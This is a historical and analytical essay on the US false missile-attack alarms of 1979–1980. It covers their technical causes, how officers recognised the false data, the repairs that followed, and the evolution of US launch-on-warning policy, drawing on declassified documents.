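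According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the rules technically called for the Pentagon duty officer to open another call, code-named NUCFLASH and meant for accidental or unexplained launches. It would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered opening it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

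Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The phrase was easy to misunderstand. In the March 1980 tests, NORAD reported its confidence in the system separately from its assessment of the threat. A radar that is working properly can track an object accurately and still misidentify it. A few weeks before the Mount Hebo alarm, PARCS had produced an accurate "high confidence" track but misidentified the object, which was a piece of space debris falling out of orbit.

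Investigators suspected debris at Mount Hebo too. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that debris looked "less probable", that nobody had found a malfunction, and that the software was supposed to distinguish falling debris from a missile. A year later, Hart and Goldwater stated without any such doubt that the cause was a rocket body in low orbit, close to falling back to Earth. Their account is probably more accurate because they could draw on another year of inquiry. If so, the software failed to make a distinction that its designers had planned for.

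The alarm of March 1980 involved real missiles. A Soviet submarine force fired several from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during training. The United States had detected launches from that area before, but this time the predicted "fan" of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, after determining that the missiles were landing on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

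Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater mention four. Odom thought calling the conference was prudent, though the officers might have managed without it. His timings show that some of the response came before the discussion. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., two minutes before the conference began, and the president's airborne command post started to roll as the conference convened.

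### What a second alarm adds

The main American safeguard against such errors was dual phenomenology, which required two kinds of sensor using different physics to detect an attack. A hot spot on the ground may look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but no radar will track it across the sky. Nor does the moon, which returns a radar echo, give off the heat of a missile launch. Two sensors of the same kind protect against fewer errors. A second radar on the West Coast could have exposed a defect in the Mount Hebo radar, but it might have misclassified the same falling rocket body for the same reason. SAC's successor, Strategic Command, later also used dual phenomenology to determine the threat level of a possible missile event detected from space, according to the Nautilus Institute, a research group.

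Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacks occur on average once in 100 years, and that a warning system detects 95 percent of them but also gives two false alarms a year. Over 10,000 years, the system would detect 95 of 100 attacks and give 20,000 false alarms. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an alarm is real is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, which here is 95 out of 20,095, or about half of one percent.

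Suppose there is a second system with the same error rates, and an alarm counts only if both systems give one within ten minutes of each other. About 90 of the 100 attacks will set off both. If the systems' false alarms are independent, they will coincide only once or twice in 10,000 years, so a double alarm is about 98 percent likely to be real.

Finally, suppose both systems send their data through the same processor, and once every ten years a fault in it produces a false attack signal on both channels. This adds 1,000 false double alarms and lowers the chance that a double alarm is real to about 8 percent.

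| Evidence (illustrative numbers) | True alarms in 10,000 years | False alarms in 10,000 years | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 95 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Two independent alarms | 90 | 1.5 | 98% |
| Two alarms through a shared processor | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |

The shared processor can cause common-mode failure, in which one fault corrupts several channels that were supposed to check each other. Even if a more reliable processor produced a false double alarm only once a century, as often as a real attack occurs in the example, the chance that a double alarm was real would still be slightly below half. A check that bypasses the processor helps much more. SAC and the Pentagon had such a check for the satellites and PAVE PAWS, whose data they received directly, but they depended on NORAD for every other sensor.

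The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a crisis that made an attack a hundred times as likely, a single alarm in the example would be real about 32 percent of the time instead of 0.5 percent. The sensor and its threshold would be the same, and the data on the screen could be too.

Turner made a similar calculation for three independent systems, each with two false warnings a year. If a warning from any one of them is enough, there are six false warnings a year. If a second system has to corroborate the warning, using a somewhat lower threshold, there is one every 31 years. If all three have to agree, there is one every 24,000 years. He warned that false detections in different systems might not be independent.

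Corroboration also takes time. If one system gives 20 minutes' notice of an impact and the system that must confirm it gives 10, waiting for confirmation leaves 10 minutes before impact. Turner left human judgment out of his calculations and thought people could always be added to supervise and to handle situations the designers had not foreseen, though he acknowledged that this might go against the accepted philosophy.

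### How rare were false alarms?

Two papers written for the government around 1970 gave very different impressions of the danger. One, the White House's *Talking Paper on Firing on Warning Issue* (Lynn 1969), was written in May 1969, after two senators had suggested launching American missiles on warning instead of building a defense against Soviet ones. In it, Larry Lynn of the National Security Council staff gave Henry Kissinger arguments against the idea to use with newspaper columnists. According to the paper, half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar were false, and the infrared satellite then in development might give one false alarm a year (summarized in National Security Archive 2019).

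Two years later the aerospace contractor McDonnell Douglas assessed launch on warning for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its report, *Technological Feasibility of Launch-On-Warning and Flyout Under Attack* (1971), called the probability of a false alarm from any one warning system "negligible". It called the chance of correlated false alarms at the same time "infinitesimal" for two systems that measured entirely different phenomena.

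The White House wanted to discredit firing on warning, so it had a motive to emphasize the sensors' faults. But Lynn's paper is more credible because it also included the satellite figure, which supported the opposing case. Even the true reports gave little reason to fire. Nobody attacked the United States, so any real launches that the over-the-horizon radar detected were tests, training or space flights.

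The contractor's claim about single systems is hard to defend because the rate of false alarms has to be compared with the frequency of attacks. In the example above, even if a machine watching the whole Soviet Union day and night gave only one false alarm a year, a single alarm would still be false about 99 times in 100.

The claim about two systems is much stronger, and the example supports it for sensors whose errors are independent. A chance coincidence once in several thousand years may fairly be called infinitesimal. But using different physics makes only the sensors independent. A fault in equipment that handles both sets of data can still cause a false alarm, as in 1979 and 1980, when NORAD computer faults put attacks on officers' screens that no sensor had reported. Sensors based on different physics could not have resolved the Kuril alarm either, because those missiles had hot motors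 and returned radar echoes like any others. The officers had to wait a few minutes to find out where the missiles would land.

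## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's computers displayed nonexistent Soviet attacks on American screens four times. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, credited people with containing the damage. He called those who read the warning data "human safeguards" because officers would compare a computer's warning with other evidence before anyone took an irreversible step. His claim did not cover reversible steps. During the alarms, fighters and command aircraft took off and bomber crews started their engines.

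All four alarms came from the 427M system, NORAD's computers inside Cheyenne Mountain. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO 1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. One part handled messages to and from the outside, another processed warnings, and a third tracked satellites.

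### The test scenario of November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD was testing software on the same 427M computers that handled live warnings, and a simulated mass attack from the test appeared on the live display. The fullest official account is Brown's explanation to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*.

The computers immediately and automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell that it was false and started the procedures for responding to a mass missile raid. At the Pentagon, the senior duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

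Within about a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed things that could not have happened in a real mass attack, and NORAD's staff began to notice them too. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles that NORAD's display showed on their way.

**In under six minutes.** The conference dismissed the attack as false, and nobody called the president into it.

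The National Security Archive reports that NORAD had meanwhile launched ten fighters and that the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had taken off without the president or the defense secretary. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert that day. Brown's statement is more credible because he was reporting to the president on orders that others could check.

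Brown's timing is more open to question. In its summary of further documents posted in 2020, the National Security Archive wrote that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. By Brown's account, everyone had known for at least two minutes by then that there was no attack.

The two accounts can't both be right if they refer to NORAD's formal assessment. Under the White House rules of 1977, a formal report of an attack would have led to a missile attack conference, and nobody ever convened one. So either NORAD never formally reported an attack, or the Pentagon broke the rules. Some of NORAD's staff may also have believed the attack was real for longer than Brown told Carter. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that December that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, but they, like Brown, were defending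 their own organization. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent to brief NATO allies, repeats the six-minute figure but adds little support, because the information evidently came from the Pentagon.

### When did Odom wake Brzezinski?

The best-known story about November 9 probably happened on another night. Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. However, Gates blamed exercise tapes that someone had put into the computer, which suggests that the calls came in November.

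After the 2020 release, Kimball redated the call to June 3, 1980, and most of the evidence favors that date. The June alarm started at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, long enough for three telephone calls. SAC was preparing its bombers, which Brzezinski had asked Odom to confirm. Odom monitored the Pentagon's conference that night and called it "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. The figure of 2,200 also looks like a result of the June fault, which replaced zeros with 2s, but the figure of 250 does not.

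In November, by contrast, officials told reporters that the alarm had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of an early press report. They may have been hiding the call to avoid frightening the public, as the Archive suspected in 2012. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive 2022) adds a third night, October 3, 1979, when the Pentagon woke Odom himself over the Mount Hebo radar alarm. A story retold years later could easily have merged these nights. Kimball's version mixes two of them, dating the call to June but attributing it to the simulated attack of November. UPI (2019) puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., perhaps because of Brzezinski's story.

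### Twos in place of zeros

The alarms of 1980 started in the equipment that carried NORAD's results to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent those posts filler messages to show that the lines were working. The filler had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A device called a multiplexer assembled each message. When one of its chips failed, the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

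NORAD's staff could not see the error because their own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. They also had no display of what they were sending to everyone else.

The fault first appeared on May 28, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Thousands also flashed up at the alternate command center in Maryland. The display was too brief for anyone to act on, and NORAD began a technical investigation. It had not found the cause when the fault returned six days later. Brown gave Carter this sequence for June 3 in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

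| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed; the duty officer upgrades the conference, and NORAD reports that there is no attack |
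| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater add that SAC's staff telephoned NORAD about the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of any launch. SAC soon told its crews to shut down their engines but kept them in the aircraft. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records that the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported indications of its own that night. That report could have been mistaken for corroboration.

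To find the fault, NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration as on June 3, hoping that the error would recur. It recurred on the afternoon of June 6, again sending SAC and the Pentagon false indications of an attack. Engineers had added a program to catch a repeat, but it did not identify the error immediately. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. Odom reported the same day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the president's command aircraft had not moved and that the alarm had not reached the level of a threat assessment conference.

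### What moved before anyone had judged the data

Checklists prompted most of the physical reactions. In November the procedures for a mass raid put the fighters and the command aircraft in the air within minutes, while officers were still checking the display against the sensors. Brown admitted to Carter that mistakes had been made and promised clearer rules for launching both kinds of aircraft. The State Department told the allies that the fighters had taken off "because of an alert prior to that time". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, objects that there had been no earlier alert. The sentence may only mean that the fighters left before the six minutes were up, but it explained poorly to the allies that a computer error had caused the launch.

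In June, NORAD kept its fighters on the ground, but SAC sounded its alarm in under two minutes. Brown explained that SAC took these first precautions "even when the data is known to be ambiguous". According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon, the president's command aircraft "automatically" began preparing for an emergency launch on June 3 and taxied into position. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold.

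The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. By Hart and Goldwater's account, all the command posts already believed that the data were false when the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference. The officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew that there was no threat. The officer had judged the data correctly, but under the standing procedure such a conference was also a signal for command aircraft to get ready, regardless of why it was called.

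Hart and Goldwater wrote that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to a warning. In these early steps that was true only formally, because machine output determined whether crews went to their aircraft. People then decided how long the crews stayed there.

### How the officers knew

Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for concluding within minutes that the June data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the displays followed no sequence that an attack would produce, and they differed from one command post to another. These clues were not equally reliable, and in November the officers had to rely almost entirely on the lack of sensor detections.

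The simulated attack of November was coherent because it was written to resemble a real one. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, unlike the earlier false warnings that operators had seen. The screens at SAC and the Pentagon showed the attack at the same time as NORAD's, so comparing them would have made it look more convincing. SAC and the Pentagon could tell that the attack was false because the satellites and coastal radars also reported directly to them. Without those feeds, officers there would have had to rely on NORAD, whose computers had just failed, to tell them what the sensors showed.

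In June the direct feeds were helpful but probably not essential, because SAC could find out with a telephone call that NORAD's own screen was clear.

Direct feeds are also much less useful if a sensor happens to be detecting something. Sagan argues that officers might have been more nervous, and might have launched bombers, if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. This was quite possible, because the Kuril launches of March 1980 fell between the November 1979 alarm and those of June 1980.

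The second clue, the senseless pattern, depended on the kind of fault. The number of missiles on SAC's screen jumped from 2 to 200 within seconds, and the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 ICBMs as having landed, though no one had noticed any impacts. Random faults are likely to produce such nonsense, but test scenarios and deliberate deception are not, so officers who had learned to look for it would have been poorly prepared for either.

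The screens disagreed mostly by luck, because the failed chip sent the 2s to command posts at random. If it had altered every copy of the message in the same way, a common-mode failure, SAC, the Pentagon and the alternate command center would have seen matching attacks. Only NORAD's clear screen and the direct feeds would have contradicted them.

The screens at different command posts might also have disagreed during a real attack, so a mismatch was not a sure sign of error. Charles Bowsher, the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher 1985) that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had removed about half of the differences by the time Bowsher testified.

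Hart and Goldwater worried more about missing a real attack than about starting a war by mistake. They noted "an air of confusion" on June 3 after everyone had agreed the data were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. This was a fair question, because the June 3 conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about twice the flight time of a submarine-launched missile. The senators also doubted that any checklist could cover every scenario, and wondered whether the training struck the right balance between following the list and using judgment. Brown shared some of the senators' concern, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

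In the memo where he ruled out any "irretrievable actions," Brown also conceded, according to Time, that the automated parts of the system might sometimes be misleading. The four alarms support the weaker conclusion that trained officers with a working second source of evidence recognized false data within minutes. Their success depended on their own judgment and on engineers having built that second source. Brown acknowledged this in November, when he credited the redundant warning paths for the correct decisions.

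### What had gone wrong

Officials never fully explained the November alarm. Based on Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion because the simulation was part of a software test already running on the 427M computers, and it "inexplicably" moved into the live display. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, still could not tell the Air Force whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. NORAD later acknowledged that nobody had been able to reproduce the failure.

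The test was running on live computers because NORAD had no separate computer for testing. It had seen the danger and asked for one, but was refused the money.

The June alarms apparently had a simple cause, a chip that cost 46 cents. Engineers found tarnish on its pins. Several laboratories concluded that the tarnish had not caused the failure, but investigators still blamed the chip. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. That result fits poorly with the recurrence on June 6, although an intermittent fault could have recurred once and then stopped.

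The GAO blamed the November alarm on faulty procedures and the June alarms on missing software checks on outgoing messages. The missing checks explain the June alarms better than the bad chip does. Chips fail in any large system, but this failure could look like an attack because the filler had the format of a warning and nothing compared the outgoing message with the data behind it.

Hart and Goldwater also blamed the government's purchasing rules. The Air Force had to buy warning computers under the same procedures as computers for payroll and leave records. The senators thought this guaranteed that the equipment would be obsolete, and they wanted an exemption. The GAO found no document linking the purchasing rules to the false alarms or to the 427M's five-year delay. It attributed the delay to fragmented management and to a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs that NORAD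 must use the military's standard computers, which were not designed to process events as they happened. NORAD's programmers spent almost a quarter of their resources adapting the standard software, and 49 warning requirements were postponed because the machines had too little capacity.

The two reports disagree less than they seem to. Hart and Goldwater mainly explained why the system was outdated, while the GAO also explained why it had given false warnings. The GAO has the stronger case on the false warnings, since a modern computer that sent the same filler message without checking it could have failed in the same way.

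### Brezhnev's complaint

On November 13, 1979, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered an oral message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, which Secretary of State Vance passed to Carter (Vance, 1979). Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had known of it at the time, which he took to mean that the world could come to the brink without American leaders knowing. He said such errors had to be ruled out, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He also remarked that although the Americans blamed a computer, people had made the decisions that followed.

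Brown's argument for human safeguards could not satisfy this demand, because he expected more false warnings and relied on officers to catch them, whereas Brezhnev wanted none. No warning system could have met that standard, but Brezhnev had a point about relying on people, because Moscow might see the aircraft taking off but could not see American officers comparing screens.

Both governments also treated the exchange as a political matter. NATO was due to decide in December whether to put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the State Department feared that Moscow would use the incident to turn allies against the plan. The American reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the draft reply was insulting. He privately warned that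 such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and said the complacency about them disturbed him. When Dobrynin raised the June alarms, Edmund Muskie, who had replaced Vance, answered that human judgment was a safeguard against a false signal leading to war.

### The repairs and their price

After the November 1979 false alarm, Brown told Carter that he had eliminated the possibility of a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect a test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. Test data from the Australian station was still mistaken for real data the following March, but the advance notice Brown had demanded let everyone recognize the mistake quickly. A separate $16 million test site in Colorado Springs, which began work in September 1980, was a stronger remedy. It worked like the system inside the mountain, so programmers no longer had to test on live computers.

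After the June fault, NORAD first switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which could not produce some of the displays for detailed attack assessment. NORAD also opened permanent voice lines to the other command posts so that officers could quickly identify false displays. Engineers then replaced the filler with an ordinary line test that contained no missile numbers, and gave NORAD a screen that showed its outgoing messages. They also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the message has changed on the way, the codes will almost certainly differ.

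In November 1979, the computers sent the warning to other command centers automatically. By 1981, according to the GAO, NORAD's commander released all outgoing warnings, which gave a person authority over that step.

The other change was SAC's new rule for alerting the bombers, which required either direct sensor data or a statement of NORAD's confidence in the warning system, according to *3/6 June False Indications*. The rule protected well against a faulty link like the one in June, because NORAD could report at once that it had sent no warning, but less well against an error inside NORAD, where officers might report high confidence in equipment that was displaying a simulation. Both changes also took time, and the bombers might have only minutes to escape.

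In 1985 Bowsher told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the specific causes of the false alarms but that "false events have not stopped". The replacement computers, once due by 1987, would not be ready before 1992. Bowsher also thought American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in 1979 and 1980. Hart and Goldwater had denied that the country was in any way close to unleashing nuclear war. Both judgments are defensible, because an unnecessary bomber alert is a premature reaction but is still many steps short of an attack.

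### Keeping assessment apart from response

Hart and Goldwater found that responsibility for missile warning was scattered across the Air Force. SAC ran the sensors, a second command ran the communications, a third developed new equipment, and NORAD's American component still ran the command post and interpreted the data. Nearly everyone the senators consulted wanted to put all of it under one commander, and SAC was one of the two obvious candidates.

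The senators agreed that one commander should manage the equipment, but they advised against making the same commander responsible for both judging an attack and responding to it. They argued that the two jobs required different considerations and would both come at a moment of extreme tension. SAC's first duty in an attack was to save its bombers, which gave it good reason to treat a doubtful warning as real. NORAD had no bombers to save, so it was freer to say that it saw nothing. On June 3, SAC acted on the display while NORAD contradicted what the display showed, which is roughly how the division was supposed to work.

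The division of labor between the command that assessed attacks and the commands that might respond depended on the link between them, which is where the June fault occurred. The senators did not discuss this drawback of separation. A single headquarters would have needed fewer such links, but it would have had nobody outside to telephone, and an error like November's, which started inside the assessing command, would have been harder to catch. The senators' advice therefore seems right as long as the responding command keeps some sensor data of its own.

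In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written in June 1980, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack, so that a president would depend less on the warning and could respond at a time of his own choosing instead of within the five or ten minutes that NORAD could give him.

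## Launch on warning and the minutes left for a decision

By October 1979, the American war plan included an option to fire land-based missiles while Soviet warheads were still in flight. During that time, only sensors and computers could show that an attack was happening. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were therefore more dangerous than they would have been if the United States had firmly planned to absorb an attack before replying.

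### Four moments to fire

Governments have considered four options for when to fire nuclear missiles. Preemption means firing first because intelligence indicates that an enemy is preparing to attack. Launch on warning means firing between the first detection of an attack and the first impact. A government can also wait for the first explosions and fire while the rest of the attack is still arriving. Ride-out means absorbing the attack before deciding whether and how to retaliate.

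Soviet planners had separate terms for the last three. Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s, explained them in handwritten notes that Pavel Podvig published on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project website (2019).

| Moment of firing | American term | Soviet term |
|---|---|---|
| After detection, before any warhead lands | Launch on warning; officially also launch under attack | *Vstrechnyy udar* |
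| After the first explosions, during the attack | Sometimes launch under attack | *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* |
| After the attack | Ride-out | *Otvetnyy udar* |

American officials once distinguished between responding to bombs already falling and responding to an attack that only sensors had reported. Robert Fearey of the State Department treated these as separate cases in 1958, when he considered when Washington would still have time to consult London before firing. About 20 years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff added "launch under attack" to their dictionary of military terms and defined it as a launch after tactical warning but "prior to first impact", which is the same as launch on warning.

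Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, told the National Security Archive that Strategic Air Command (SAC) used the term "launch under attack" in a stricter sense. He said it applied to commanders who had advance authority to fire but had to wait until someone had confirmed the attack.

A convincing sensor error could meet the Joint Chiefs' definition because it did not require an explosion, although "under attack" suggests one. Translators have made the opposite mistake with the Soviet terms, often rendering *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as "launch on warning", which makes Soviet plans look more dependent on sensors than Khromov thought they were. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists only a first strike, a launch-on-warning strike and a retaliatory strike, with no separate category for the Soviet middle option.

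### A budget of minutes

In 1961 Senator John Stennis asked Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, whether 15 minutes' warning was enough to launch American weapons before Soviet ones landed. McNamara said it was, because there would be time to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and many of the Atlas missiles. The Minuteman, which arrived the next year, was faster. The secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that a group of 20 could leave within thirty seconds, which left human decisions and communications as the slowest steps.

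Estimates of the time needed for a launch differ widely. In its 1971 study, McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes to decode messages and transmit the launch command, and another 11 for the crews to receive, decode, authenticate and execute it. Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew from 1972 to 1974, estimated that the launch took three minutes at most.

According to the contractor, six minutes had once been enough for the crews, but the Air Force had lengthened the interval to 11 so that no crew would try to launch before all of them had finished preparing. The 11 minutes were therefore a rule that the Air Force could shorten by order. SAC's planners had wanted quicker checklists since 1968. Blair's figure is probably the better guide to the 1970s.

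Analysts at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, measured to a more useful point in 1975. They estimated that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The altitude matters because a missile that has just left its silo is still vulnerable to nuclear explosions overhead. Subtracting these estimates from the warning time gives the minutes left for everything before the order:

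| Minutes | ICBM attack | SLBM attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | About 30 | 15 or less |
| Satellite warning | 25 to 30 | Less than 15 |
| Left for assessment, conference and decision, if launch takes 7 (RAND) | 18 to 23 | Less than 8 |
| The same, if launch takes 15 (McDonnell Douglas) | 10 to 15 | None |

The ICBM column agrees with what Commander James Martin told a government advisory committee in the early 1970s, that "there's about 20 minutes in there" for a president to decide. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest how much of that time officers would have needed to assess a warning. They took almost six minutes to dismiss the simulated attack of November 1979. If the president then took seven, the top of Brzezinski's range, the total would be 13 minutes, which is within the time in the ICBM column but not the SLBM column. On June 3, 1980, the last conference ended after an ICBM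 would already have landed. Officers might reach a conclusion faster in a real attack, since each new sensor would confirm it.

SLBMs could also disrupt a launch that had already begun. SAC worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from escaping before Soviet ICBMs arrived. McDonnell Douglas thought the Soviet Union would not be able to do this for several years.

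The threat to command posts was more immediate. In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts studied an attack on American forces already on high alert and calculated that command and communications systems would come under attack 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. That was too little time to assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order, whatever the equipment and procedures. Launch on warning was therefore most practical against an attack by ICBMs alone, and a careful Soviet planner had good reason to use submarines as well.

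### From McNamara's refusal to Reagan's directive

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who later became Kennedy's science adviser, told President Eisenhower in 1959 that better sensors could give the United States time to fire its missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. The National Security Council's planning board was more cautious. It pointed out that a missile could not be recalled after launch and thought it "essential" not to fire one on a false warning.

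McNamara reportedly refused to consider launch on warning. When General Bernard Schriever used it to justify MIDAS, an early infrared satellite, McNamara was "furious", a witness recalled. He told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles for enough of them to survive an attack. The story depends on one person's memory, but it is consistent with McNamara's decision in August 1962 not to deploy MIDAS, which he made partly because hardened silos made early warning less important.

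The military kept preparing to launch on warning. In 1968 SAC's planners called "fire on warning" the best military answer to a pindown attack. They recognized that it was "politically unacceptable" but expected the objections to weaken. They also listed what it would require, including streamlined procedures for the national leadership and new safety rules. Blair recalls practicing launch on warning "a hundred times" in his two years as a launch officer.

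Meanwhile, American diplomats were telling the Soviet Union how dangerous launch on warning would be. At arms control talks in 1970, Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, asked whether governments should fire missiles on the "possibly fallible" signals of a warning system. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer there, complained to an American general that "as a military man" he should know the answer. Smith then cited Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. Ogarkov had a point, since American crews were soon drilling for it.

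By 1975 senior officials preferred to stay vague about whether the United States would launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting that December, Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone". Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in appearing irrational to Moscow. The Air Force then proposed firing a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite signal, to prove that the United States could launch on warning. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defense secretary, canceled the demonstration, perhaps because it was too controversial.

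Launch under attack entered the war plan on October 1, 1979, as an option for Minuteman missiles only. Harold Brown's own policy review had recommended waiting. It called the option an "interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence", to be ready in 1981 or 1982 and kept out of the plan until it fitted the other options. SAC later persuaded Brown that bombers and submarine missiles had to take part, which turned the limited option into a major attack.

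In 1980 Carter's Presidential Directive 59 called for preplanned launch-on-warning options but did not make their use American policy. Under Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), issued in 1981, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. Bombers, which could turn back, had to be ready to take off on warning.

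The Archive's editors read NSDD-13 as apparently forbidding the launch of ICBMs on warning while keeping the option to launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs defined the two as the same act. The directive therefore limited what the United States would depend on, but a president could still order everything he could before.

### The arguments and the replies

The case for launch on warning began with the vulnerability of missile silos. *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a Heritage Foundation paper, quotes Brown's warning that within a year or two the Soviet Union could put most American silos at risk with a fairly small share of its ICBMs. If so, missiles held back until an attack landed might be destroyed before they could be launched.

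Brown's premise was reasonable, but it did not mean the United States would be unable to retaliate. Henry Kissinger pointed out in 1975 that it could also respond with bombers and submarines. RAND's analysts thought people exaggerated the danger to the silos, and that saving the ICBMs was not important enough to require such a commitment. The Congressional Research Service (1981) reviewed nine proposals for dealing with the problem, including defending the new MX missile with interceptors, moving it among many shelters, and relying on bombers and submarines alone. Launch on warning had the advantage of looking easy, and Brown had predicted in 1970 that the United States could achieve it "relatively easily" within a few years.

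Supporters of launch on warning had a stronger argument about deterrence. An attacker who even suspects that the silos will be empty has less reason to attack. Both Brown and the RAND analysts therefore wanted the capability without a declared policy of using it. K. Wayne Smith, who worked for Kissinger, replied that the capability might push either side into acting too soon in a crisis.

Supporters of keeping an adversary uncertain about launch on warning also tended to overlook the risk of a mistaken launch. A government can bluff about its intentions, but the missiles, crews and procedures behind the bluff have to be ready. The risk depends largely on that readiness, whatever the president privately intends.

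In the fall of 1979 William Odom, whom the Pentagon had woken that October over the Mount Hebo radar alarm, criticized the new option in a memo to Brzezinski. He wrote that American warning was "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. The targets were mainly "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional forces, so he argued that the strike would achieve little and could still provoke a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the larger attack's warheads, an effect called fratricide. Odom wanted Brzezinski to ask Brown to withdraw the option, but Brzezinski probably did not pass the memo on.

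Odom's point about targets is hard to rebut for the option as it then existed, but planners could change the targets. A Pentagon review led by Leon Sloss had already recommended a broader set that included command posts and nonnuclear targets while keeping civilian deaths as low as possible. This change would have made the strike more useful, though many Soviet military targets were near cities.

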